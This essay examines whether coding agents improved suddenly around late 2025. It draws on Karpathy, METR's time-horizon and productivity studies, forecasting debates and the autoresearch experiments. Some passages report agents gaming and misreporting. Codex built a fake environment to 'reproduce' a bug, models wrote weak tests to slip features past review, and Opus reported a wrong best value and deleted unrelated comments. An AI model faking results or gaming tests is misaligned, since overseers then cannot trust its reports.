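*Are We In A Coding Overhang?* appeared on LessWrong within a day of Karpathy's December post about feeling behind. The title adapts a phrase from July 2020, when Andy Jones asked whether there was an "AI overhang", meaning that companies could already build far larger models than GPT-3 but hadn't yet. In a coding overhang, programmers already have the tools but don't use their full ability. The post suggested that even people at the leading companies were trying to catch up with roughly tenfold improvements that depended only on the user's skill.

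One commenter agreed, and thought that harnesses could also improve a great deal. He found that Claude Code produced noticeably better work if he asked it to review its own code, and suggested asking it to attack a security feature it had just written. He considered himself fairly good with agents but still felt he was doing "a quite horrible job". He suspected that companies' working methods were an even larger obstacle, because they predated agents.

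This reading fits part of Karpathy's history. By October he had tried agents only "a few times" on nanochat, and in January he wrote that they became especially useful once he had adapted to them. It also fits Cherny's remark that new colleagues sometimes get more out of a model because they have no memories of older ones. Cherny also told people to "just dive in" in Fortune (2026), and said that everyone on the Claude Code team writes code, including the finance person.

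Cherny runs the product he was recommending. If a customer gets poor results, the idea of an overhang implies that the customer's technique is at fault and that the customer should use the product more. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) cites his statement that he hadn't written any code for more than two months, but his conditions were unusually favourable, because few customers know Claude Code as well as the person who created it.

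Willison's experience counts against the idea that skill was the main obstacle. He was already writing guides to coding agents in September 2025, but he didn't rely on Claude Code for daily work until Opus 4.5 came out. If lack of skill had held him back, he would have had to gain that skill in the same few weeks that the new model appeared. Even the commenter who believed in the overhang called Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then ten months old, "barely usable", and compared the progress since then to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The two explanations are compatible if skill only starts to help once a model is reliable enough, because until then even a programmer who knows every feature of the harness has to keep correcting the model's mistakes.

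### Osmani's 80% problem

Osmani accepted that the change was real, but mainly for personal projects, first versions of a product that only need to be "good enough", and young companies with small teams and no old code. In these settings, the owner can throw code away without persuading anyone, and a few people can keep the whole program in their heads.

Even a correct change to an older program can cause problems if it breaks a rule that nobody wrote down. Suppose the photo program in the `--quiet` example has been in use for ten years, and a second program, written by someone who has since left, reads the lines it prints to find out which files to back up. An agent could add the option correctly and pass every test, but the first person to use it would stop the backups. A long-serving colleague might remember the second program. Osmani argues that the agent works just as confidently whether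 or not it has the information it needs.

Osmani was more worried that programmers would stop understanding their code. Claude once built a feature that he had put off for days. The tests passed, so he skimmed the code and merged it, but three days later he couldn't explain how it worked. He thinks reviewing turns into "rubber stamping" when an agent produces code faster than people can read it, and he cites data in which review times rose almost as much as the number of finished changes. He also cites Yoko Li on the temptation to keep going. She writes that the agent gets perhaps 10% of a feature wrong, and the programmer decides to fix it with five more minutes of prompting and is still at it five hours later.

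Cherny agreed with part of this. According to Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic*, he regards coding as essentially solved for programs that resemble what models have seen in training, such as those built with the common web tools React and TypeScript. Karpathy had described nearly the same limit in October, when he said that agents did well on things that occur often on the internet. Cherny differed from Karpathy and Osmani mainly about how long this limit would last, because he expected coding to be essentially solved for most mainstream programs within months.

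He also disputed the forecast of a "slopacolypse". Osmani quotes him betting that models will get better at writing clean code and repairing existing code, and saying that in the meantime it helps to have the model review its work in a fresh context window. A fresh window helps because it doesn't contain the reasoning that led to the mistake. But this review wouldn't save the backups in the photo program, because the reviewing model would have no information about the second program either.

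Spotify is a better counterexample, because it has a large, established product. Fortune (2026) reported that engineers there could start work with an agent during their commute and merge the result into production before they reached the office. Gustav Söderström, one of its leaders, said that the company had shipped more than 50 features in 2025 with such methods. This shows that agents could be useful in an old code base, but not how much supervision those features needed or whether anyone could explain the code three days later. Most of 2025 also came before Opus 4.5, so the figure is weak evidence about a change in December.

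Orosz expected both benefits and harm. In the points from his article that Conffab (2026) reprinted, he predicts that more generated code will lead to more problems and that weak engineering practices will start to hurt sooner. A team with poor tests could previously rely on its programmers having at least thought about each line as they typed it.

### The loss of a skill

Karpathy's remark that his ability to write code by hand was starting to fade attracted almost as much attention as the 80/20 figures. It made the headline of Business Insider's *Ex-Tesla AI head has seen a 'phase shift in software engineering'*. ShiftMag focused more on his comment that programming in English hurt the ego a bit, and thought he had named a discomfort that many developers feel but rarely express. According to *Cognitive Debt in the Claude Code Era* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen built an essay around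 the admission. The essay was about writing, "cognitive debt" and the long-term harm of leaving mental work to AI.

Orosz described the change as a loss in *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, published in The Pragmatic Engineer. He accepted that AI would probably write most of his code, since it was faster, achieved similar results, and was better than him in languages he knew less well. But it had taken him years to become good at programming, and he wrote that "it feels like something valuable is being taken away, and suddenly". Some of his best memories of the work were of holding several ideas in his head while typing and then seeing the program run. He wondered whether he might find the same concentration in larger problems while agents wrote the code.

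In the Hacker News discussion that bigwheels started, people argued about Karpathy's prediction that agents would divide engineers who like coding from those who like building. A user called jimbokun thought directing agents was simply management and found it odd to call it building. Another, Ronsenshi, compared programming to a jigsaw puzzle, saying that most people do one because they enjoy putting it together, while some apparently just want the picture.

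Osmani accepts Karpathy's distinction between writing code and reading it, but fears that programmers who no longer write code may not notice when their reviews stop being any good. He tries to write some features by hand, works out the test cases before the agent starts, and asks the agent to justify its approach. He also mentions early evidence that junior developers who rely on AI for everything feel less confident about solving problems, but he doesn't name a study, and confidence is a poor measure of skill.

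### "It works now", for the sixth time

Hacker News commenters also expressed a good deal of impatience. These are the opinions of people who chose to comment, so they don't show how common any view was among programmers.

The most detailed comment came from a user called Macha, who described each generation of tools. Macha wrote that ChatGPT's answers in 2023 and 2024 were wrong more than 70% of the time. The autocomplete tools of late 2024 and early 2025 kept guessing wrongly and got in the way of older, more reliable autocomplete, and early versions of Cursor lost track after about three prompts. By late 2025, agents could handle narrow, mechanical jobs, such as replacing a library's old functions with new ones throughout a program, which Macha found useful but "not life changing". People had called the tools revolutionary all along, and Macha understood why others no longer cared when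 told "for the sixth time" that "it works now".

Macha nevertheless thought that it did work in early 2026. A developer could now describe a feature's requirements and design, let an agent write the code, and send back written corrections until it was right. This is stronger testimony than an enthusiast's because each of the earlier tools had left Macha unimpressed. Willison found a similar case in Max Woolf, a self-described sceptic about coding with agents. He recommended Woolf's long account of projects that began with simple programs for collecting data about YouTube videos and grew much more ambitious.

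Macha's remaining complaint was that colleagues copied a customer's requirements into Claude or Cursor and shipped whatever passed the existing tests, without understanding much of it. This gave Macha more work reviewing their changes. When they still wrote the code themselves, they tested it more and were better prepared to support it in use. An individual's report of higher output, including Karpathy's, leaves out any extra work that falls on other people. Karpathy mostly avoided this problem in January because he read his own agents' code.

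The user shawabawa3 described a gradual change rather than a turning point, comparing it to the frog in slowly heated water. He had pasted more and more into ChatGPT, moved on to prompts inside the editor and then to agents, and one day realised that he barely wrote code by hand. He thought his code had improved because the agents did tidying that he had never bothered to do. Another user, phailhaus, replied that models do well because they draw on all public code and most people's daily work "really isn't that unique".

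Another user doubted that agents could do much for game developers, because it seemed almost impossible to write down in advance what makes a game good. That was a reasonable inference from Karpathy's advice to give agents success criteria, but Willison, at least, had a different experience the following autumn. He told Claude Opus 5.5 that his strategy game wasn't fun enough, and the model spent 12 hours playing it and adjusting the rules. Willison found the result "deeply entertaining".

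A commenter under Osmani's article advised readers not to take Karpathy too seriously, arguing that most AI researchers are at best passable software engineers. That objection would apply to his criticism in October as much as to his praise in January. His job at Anthropic is a better reason for caution, since Axios reported that he joined the team that gives Claude its core knowledge and abilities. But he took the job almost four months after the January post.

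### What it meant for forecasts

In October, Patel had treated Karpathy's trouble with nanochat as evidence about *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over coding, then AI research, and then improve very rapidly. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) did the same, presenting the interview as an argument against a take-off as early as the scenario described. FutureSearch had helped write the scenario's forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive.

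It was tempting to turn the argument round once agents wrote most of Karpathy's code. The author of *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* asked in what circumstances superhuman coders would *not* arrive by the end of 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors of *AI 2027*, replied, and the author then added a more cautious calculation. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Five doublings would bring it to a month of work:

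5 × 2⁵ = 160 hours

At five months per doubling, models would reach that point with a 50% success rate around January 2028, and with an 80% success rate in April 2029.

Another commenter argued that Opus 4.5 must be better at coding than a co-founder of OpenAI and the creator of Claude Code, since both let it write their code. Others replied that people delegate work for many reasons. One asked whether an editor that can rename a function throughout a program is a better programmer than its user. Another said he wrote only about 1% of his code by hand but still had to choose the design and stop Claude from taking shortcuts. Karpathy was in the same position in January, so his 80% figure is not evidence that the model was a superhuman coder.

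The *AI 2027* forecasters did shorten their timelines. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They date its arrival to the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. They cited new time-horizon results, a shorter estimate of the doubling time, how impressive Kokotajlo found Opus 4.6, and Claude Code's annualised revenue, which had passed $2.5 billion by early February, but did not cite Karpathy's change of mind.

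Progress in coding is weaker evidence against Patel's view. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, written a week after Opus 4.5 came out, Patel (2025) was still moderately pessimistic about the short term. He observed that AI companies were paying for specially built environments to teach models individual skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. A system that learned on the job as people do wouldn't need this. Companies had trained coding skills most heavily in this way, so Patel should have expected a large improvement in coding even if he was right about everything else.

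Wiblin, who opened his July episode with Karpathy's reversal, made a related point about research. Writing code is only one part of developing AI, and it takes up less of researchers' time as agents do more of it. If coding takes a share *c* of the work and agents make it *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by this factor:

1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*)

If coding is 40% of the work and agents do it five times as fast, research goes 1.47 times as fast. Even if code appeared instantly, the speedup would be only 1.67 times, and it could reach 2 only if coding had taken half of the time. The formula leaves out new kinds of work that faster coding makes possible, so it may understate the effect. It also leaves out the shortage of chips for experiments, which Wiblin considered the more serious limit.

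AI had nevertheless begun to help develop AI. Fortune reported in February that OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Wiblin brought his AGI forecast about a year closer, partly because useful agents had arrived about a year before he expected. But he saw no progress on continual learning, which Karpathy had named in October as one of the main gaps, and he thought AI was still bad at messy jobs. His example was a café in Stockholm where an AI manager hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but sometimes forgot to order coffee.

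## Do measurements show a sudden improvement?

Karpathy and most of the commentators judged the new models by using them in their own work. Max Woolf, the sceptic whom Willison recommended, described the largest change. In a passage Willison quoted in February 2026, Woolf called Opus 4.5 and its successors "an order of magnitude better" than models released only months earlier. A difference that large should show up when old and new models attempt the same tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published such comparisons since March 2025.

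### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues proposed rating models by the length of the tasks they can do. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours, because the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 is 2. Each agent makes six attempts at every task. A program marks the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. METR then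 fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *H* is the agent's horizon, the curve has this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ)

A larger *b* means that success drops faster as tasks get longer. With *b* = 1, an agent with a five-hour horizon would succeed at 83% of one-hour tasks and 33% of ten-hour tasks.

METR times people who don't know the code beforehand, so they are more like new hires than the owner of a project. Karpathy had designed nanochat himself, so a job on it that would take METR's professionals five hours might have taken him one. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with criteria that a program can check, so an agent isn't penalized for writing 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

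### The November models and the trend

On 29 January, three days after Karpathy's post, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The new set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The table shows the horizons on both sets, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Model | Release in 2025 | Original tasks | Larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
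| GPT-5 | 7 August | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | 2 h 2 min (59 min to 4 h 12 min) | Not in the January table |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | 2 h 53 min (1 h 21 min to 6 h 51 min) | Not in the January table |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |

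METR initially measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and called the improvement "on-trend" in a report that OpenAI had to approve before publication. METR added GPT-5.2 on 4 February. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January values aren't final.

Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5. If horizons double every *D* days, a model that keeps to the trend should have this horizon:

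GPT-5's horizon × 2^(109/*D*)

On METR's original tasks, the time horizon of AI models had doubled every 165 days since 2023. That trend predicts a horizon of 3 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.5, and its measured horizon was a third longer. On the larger set of tasks, the doubling time was 131 days, which predicts 6 hours 21 minutes, and Opus 4.5 fell 16% short. Whether Opus 4.5 was ahead of the trend therefore depends on the choice of tasks, and both differences are small compared with the confidence intervals. Most of the disagreement between the two sets comes from GPT-5, whose estimate rose by 55% on the larger set, while that of Opus 4.5 rose by 11%.

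The software that runs the tests matters too. When METR repeated the original tasks on a new system, Opus 4.5's lead over Sonnet 4.5 shrank from a factor of 2.4 to 1.6. Opus was still probably the better model, even though the intervals overlap, because the intervals mainly reflect how much the results might change with different tasks, and both models did the same tasks.

From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by a factor of 2.1 on the original tasks and 1.5 on the larger set. Both are far less than an order of magnitude, although Woolf wasn't talking about task length. METR's 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times out of five, stayed at about half an hour from Codex-Max to Opus 4.5, so anyone who needed that reliability had little reason to notice Opus 4.5's release.

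Progress had already sped up before Karpathy's interview. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. The doubling time is also the most dependable part of METR's results. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it while allowing for errors in the human task times. It changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

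Equal multiples, however, may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for models. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the step to Opus 4.5 more impressive than a similar multiple would have been a few years earlier. But the same applies to every advance since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already reached an hour.

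A larger step came after Karpathy's post. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March she thought this was much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, more than twice the figure for Opus 4.5, which was only two and a half months older. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. With so few hard tasks left, the interval around METR's estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even so, METR's central estimates support a break in February better than one in November.

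METR's figures might miss a change that came from the harnesses. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on LessWrong, argues that harnesses accounted for much of the improvement in 2025 and that METR doesn't test Claude Code or Codex. A commenter replied that METR had tried both and found no significant difference from its own software, and METR lists both among the harnesses it can choose from. But METR's tasks involve no user, so Plan Mode's questions can save a programmer a lot of trouble without raising an agent's score.

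METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

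Models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Karpathy had predicted this difference in his post on verifiability.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that the horizons describe real work at all. He compared them, at an 80% success rate, with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He used projections, not METR's direct measurements, but some gap is to be expected because colleagues rarely hand over a job with complete instructions and an automatic test.

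### How a steady improvement can change a habit

Programmers may switch abruptly from working by hand to using an agent even if agents improve gradually. In the earlier example, a job takes an hour by hand, instructing and checking an agent takes 20 minutes, and a failure adds the full hour. The expected time with an agent is 62 minutes if it fails at 70% of such jobs and 44 minutes if it fails at 40%, so a small loss becomes a saving of about a quarter. If the job has fifty steps, those failure rates correspond to a 2.4% and a 1.0% chance of an unnoticed mistake at each step. All these numbers are illustrative.

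METR's measurements suggest how quickly such a change could happen. Suppose GPT-5 fails at 70% of these jobs, and a model's risk of a mistake at each step is inversely proportional to its horizon. If Opus 4.5 has 1.5 times GPT-5's horizon, it fails at 55% of the jobs, and the expected time is 53 minutes. At 2.1 times the horizon, it fails at 44%, and the expected time is 46 minutes. Under these assumptions, an improvement close to the trend is enough to turn a small loss into a clear gain.

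The date of the switch depends on the programmer. If instructing the agent and checking its work take 20 minutes per job, the agent saves time once it fails at fewer than two thirds of the jobs. If stricter checking raises the total to 40 minutes, it has to fail at fewer than one third. Karpathy's standards for nanochat would have put him closer to the second case, while someone building a throwaway app could have switched months earlier.

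Checking can also take longer than planned. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex in 2025 which change had introduced a bug. Codex named a plausible change and produced a video of the program working before it and failing after it. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug, he found that Codex had built an artificial environment to fake the result.

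Luu also quotes the programmer Fabian Giesen, who has noticed "phase changes" in how he works when a task gets fast enough. If an experiment takes a fraction of a second, Giesen just tries things, but if it takes hours, he has to plan each run and keep notes. Luu sees something similar with agents. He wanted to know how many users run into a fault for each one who reports it, an analysis he would have skipped without agents because he estimated it would take him a couple of days. With agents, it took about 15 minutes of his time.

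A programmer can also get better results from the same model by choosing tasks more carefully. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Programmers who learn to recognise the first group can give those tasks to the agent and do the rest themselves. To them, the model would seem to have improved. Karpathy said in January that he had learned what agents could and couldn't do.

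Luck also matters when someone tries a model only a few times. When Luu had one GPT model repeat an optimisation task, its results typically varied by more than the gap between the average scores of the best and worst GPT set-ups he tested. Max Bittker, who runs a company that builds training environments for AI, told him that people are sometimes amazed by a new model and then notice they were still using the old one.

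Karpathy had tried agents "a few times" on nanochat. If an agent succeeds half the time, one in eight users who try it three times will see it fail every time. Bad luck could have contributed to his harsh verdict in October. Luck is less likely to explain his enthusiasm in January, because it followed several weeks of heavy use.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

METR has also tested whether AI saves experienced programmers time. In its first trial, with data from February to June 2025, METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%, but they believed that AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

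The slowdown result is now out of date, because those tools predate both GPT-5 and the November models, but the developers' misjudgement is still relevant to reports like Karpathy's. If people can be wrong even about whether a tool saves them time, his feeling of being much faster is weak evidence of a speedup. He admitted that he didn't know how to measure one. His estimate of who wrote the code is more reliable, since a programmer would almost certainly notice that he had stopped typing most of it. The trial also makes his October verdict somewhat more credible than his January one, because the developers overestimated the tools.

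METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but METR (2026) concluded that the data were unreliable. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for developers who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change. Posts that announced an "18% productivity boost" were therefore wrong, as Bowley explains.

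The main difficulty was that many developers stayed out of the study because they no longer wanted to work without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also discusses developers who held back some of their tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer withholds the five that AI speeds up, the trial shows no benefit, although AI would save 25% of the time across all ten. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task took.

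Based on conversations with participants, METR thought AI had probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The developers' refusal to work without AI is informative because it is something they did, not just something they said. But they may have refused because agents make the work more pleasant, which Karpathy also reported, and that doesn't necessarily mean agents make it faster.

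METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoided this problem by randomly assigning participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to give up AI. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot was small and used a single task. The same design, comparing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5, would have tested Karpathy's account much more directly than the trial that developers walked away from.

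### How much code agents add, and how good it is

Company figures show a large increase in code, but not whether it came gradually or in a jump in December. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Thomas Kwa of METR calculates that coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's output, provided each line is worth as much as before (Kwa 2026). He presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree. The eightfold figure covers the staff of a company that makes a coding agent, and it compares one quarter with a four-year average.

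The assumption about the value of each line is doubtful too. If agents need twice as many lines as a person for the same function, eight times the code provides four times the functionality. In Karpathy's example, the ratio was ten to one, with 1,000 lines that could have been 100.

Automatic tests also make agents' work look better than it is. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it scored the work automatically.

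In the experience of Luu and the programmers he consulted, agents often write weak tests. A compiler engineer, Em Chu, told him that models seem to aim for tests "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Luu's remedy is to have a program generate many random inputs and look for failures. He thinks this makes it safe enough to ship code that nobody has read, because he spent ten years at a chip company that reviewed little code by hand and released fewer than one serious bug a year. The company had about as many test engineers as designers, and a thousand machines running tests around the clock. He warns that without good tests, a project's quality declines faster the more code agents add. By mid-2026 he still had to check on his long-running agents regularly, and they got much less useful work done when he left them alone for a few days.

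## Did agents later work on the code where they had failed him?

In March 2026, an agent worked on nanochat's training code for two days without Karpathy's help and made training 11% faster. In October 2025, agents had mostly got in his way on the same project. But the March agent was tuning a finished program against an automatic score, and Karpathy still couldn't get one to write compact teaching code from scratch.

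### Before autoresearch

Karpathy measured progress on nanochat by the time it took to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. In October, Willison noted that a 12-hour run produced a model slightly better than GPT-2. By 31 January, matching GPT-2 took Karpathy 3.04 hours and cost about $73. Many of the improvements came from modded-nanogpt, the public project from which he had already borrowed an optimizer.

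A week later, Yuchen Jin of the University of Washington reported that he had let Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 try to speed up the training while he slept. According to gu-log, Opus cut the time by 1.7%, from 174.42 minutes to 171.40, with several small changes. Codex used the processors more efficiently but trained a worse model.

Karpathy, who had "basically failed" at the same thing, replied with reasons to distrust such gains. Some compiler settings make training 1% faster but can add 30 minutes of preparation. On a three-hour run, that saves less than two minutes, so the whole job would take about 28 minutes longer. He didn't expect a model to notice or mention this. An agent may also remove a step that converts numbers to a more precise format. Removing it saves memory and time, but the step is there to calculate the model's error accurately, so the agent would first have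 to test whether training suffers without it.

Opus failed at simpler things too. It reported that 12 was the best value for a setting when its own table showed that 20 was, and it deleted comments that had nothing to do with its task. It also broke the style rules in CLAUDE.md, although it could list every violation when Karpathy asked. It evidently still had access to the rules, so a longer context window wouldn't have solved the problem. By then Karpathy had tried two versions of automatic experiments. Neither had worked, but he had ideas for a third.

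In late February he tested a group of eight agents on nanochat, four running Claude and four running Codex. In some trials they worked as independent researchers, and in others a "chief scientist" gave tasks to junior agents. According to Rhodes in *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment*, the agents were easy to run side by side and carried out ideas well, but the ideas themselves were bad.

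### How autoresearch works

Autoresearch, which Karpathy released in early March, relies much less on an agent's judgement. It has three main files. One prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent may not change it. Another contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, in about 630 lines of Python. Karpathy writes the third, which contains instructions in plain English.

1. The agent reads the instructions, the training code and the record of earlier experiments, and chooses something to change.
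2. It edits the training file. It may adjust a number, such as the size of each training step, or rewrite part of the model.
3. The program trains a small model for exactly five minutes and calculates its score on text that it didn't train on.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. If not, it restores the previous version.
5. The agent starts again without asking anyone.

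This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight, according to Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*. The score is the number of bits per byte that the model would need to store the unseen text, using its own predictions to compress it. If *L* is the model's average error per token (measured with natural logarithms) and *b* is the average number of bytes in a token, the score is:

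*L* / (*b* ln 2)

An error of 3 with tokens of 4.5 bytes gives a score of 0.96, and lower scores are better. Because the score is measured per byte, it can be compared between models that split text into different tokens.

Because each run stops after five minutes, its score reflects both speed and quality. A larger model may learn more from each batch of text, but it gets through fewer batches, so the agent keeps it only if the benefit outweighs the delay. However, a change that helps in the first five minutes may be useless or harmful in a two-hour run.

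The task meets all three conditions in Karpathy's November post on verifiability. The two February attempts at open-ended research had relied more on the agents to decide what was worth knowing.

### What the agent found

Karpathy ran autoresearch on a 12-layer version of nanochat for about two days. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that improved the score. Karpathy then applied the successful changes to a 24-layer model, and the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Bansal (2026) reports in *Karpathy’s Autoresearch* that training had already become about an hour faster over the previous month, so this run accounts for only the last 13 minutes of the speedup.

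Karpathy told the podcast No Priors that he hadn't expected it to work, because he had two decades of experience and had already tuned the code by hand. The agent found that he had forgotten to apply weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, to one part of the model. It also found better settings for an optimizer.

In *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, Schmid describes another oversight by Karpathy, who had left a multiplier out of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next prediction. The model gives every earlier word a score and converts the scores into weights with an exponential function. If one word scores 2 points more than another, it gets e², or about 7, times the weight. The missing multiplier can increase this contrast. A multiplier of 1.5, for example, would raise the ratio to e³, or about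 20.

Some apparent improvements may be luck. If a useless change has a 2% chance of improving the score by chance, 700 useless changes would produce about 14 false successes. In a Hacker News discussion, a reader noticed that one "improvement" in the project's published chart came from changing the random seed from 42 to 137. The seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as the model's starting weights, so the agent had found a luckier run rather than a better method. The result on the 24-layer model is more convincing, since luck with one small model shouldn't carry over to a larger one. But that test combined all 20 changes, so some of them may do nothing.

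Another user, abeppu, observed that nearly all the improvements in the chart came from adjusting existing settings. He asked whether a standard tuning method would have done as well with the same number of five-minute runs. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that critics made a similar point about AutoML, the automated search for better models that Google and other companies have used for years.

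Karpathy replied that an agent can rewrite any part of the code and learn from each experiment before choosing the next. For instance, many settings have one best value, with worse results on either side, so an agent can narrow the range step by step instead of testing every value. But he agreed that the agent had mostly tuned existing settings, and he didn't provide the comparison abeppu had asked for. He said models seemed "cagy" and "scared" when a problem was too open-ended. He blamed the lack of new research ideas half on the models and half on people's skill in using them.

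A second round supports Karpathy's side of the argument better. He told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, and it added new components to the model as well as adjusting settings. By his account, training time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65. In October he had told Patel that models couldn't fit other people's techniques into nanochat. The agent now could, though it still needed him to tell it where to look.

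### A different job from writing nanochat

About 680 of the agent's 700 attempts failed. That would have been intolerable in October, because reading each change for five minutes would have taken Karpathy 58 hours. With autoresearch, the program rejected the failures automatically, so they used only computer time. An agent that is wrong 97% of the time can be valuable for this job, but one that helps write a program has to be right much more often. The success of autoresearch is weak evidence that agents had become better programmers, because the job had also changed to one where failures mattered less.

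The score doesn't measure clarity either, so a change that speeds up training counts as an improvement even if it adds 50 lines that students can't follow. Most of Karpathy's October complaints were about code like that, and the experiments didn't test whether agents had stopped writing it. He also gave the agent a working program, whereas in October he was still deciding how its parts should fit together.

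Karpathy's micro-gpt, which contains everything needed to train a language model in about 200 lines of Python, was a closer repeat of the October test. He asked an agent to reduce the training process to its simplest form, but it couldn't. He told No Priors that the agent completely understood his finished version and could explain it to students. He saw his own contribution as the few ideas the agent hadn't been able to come up with. He didn't name the model or describe his instructions, but in March he was still better than an agent at the kind of code he had wanted for nanochat.

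In that interview he also repeated his October phrase, warning that if people tried to go too far ahead with agents, "the whole thing is net not useful". He said working with an agent felt like talking to a brilliant PhD student and a 10-year-old at the same time. He again blamed training on checkable tasks, which does little to teach a model what a user meant or when to ask a question.

The method also works on other kinds of code when there is a good way to score the results. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of it on Liquid, the company's 20-year-old template engine. According to Willison, about 120 experiments led to 93 sets of changes and made Liquid 53% faster on its benchmarks. Willison pointed out that this wouldn't have been possible without Liquid's 974 automatic tests. The agent needed them to check that the faster code still produced the right pages.

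Karpathy had cited agents' trouble with nanochat as a reason to expect slower progress in AI research. After autoresearch, he predicted that all the leading laboratories would use swarms of agents to tune small models and then try the best ideas on larger ones. He called the remaining work "just engineering", though he acknowledged that the laboratories' code was far more complex than his 630 lines. Kahn also stresses that the agent improved a much smaller model, not itself. METR (2026) lists the nanochat speedups among anecdotes about AI's contributions to AI research, alongside other evidence such as benchmarks.

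### How much work he handed over

Agents' share of Karpathy's coding kept growing after January. In a March interview with No Priors, he put it at "a lot more than" 80%. He also said he had hardly typed a line since December, which may not be literally true, since someone had to write the parts of micro-gpt that the agent couldn't. But he was describing a large change in how he worked. He now spent his days giving instructions to agents, sometimes for 16 hours.

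He recommended running several agents at once on features that wouldn't interfere with one another, and deciding how closely to review their work by how much one cared about the code. His January advice for important code, to watch them "like a hawk", was stricter. When an agent failed, he tended to think he hadn't given it good enough instructions or a good enough memory tool. He might be right, but anyone who blames the user for most failures will find it hard to notice the agent's limits.

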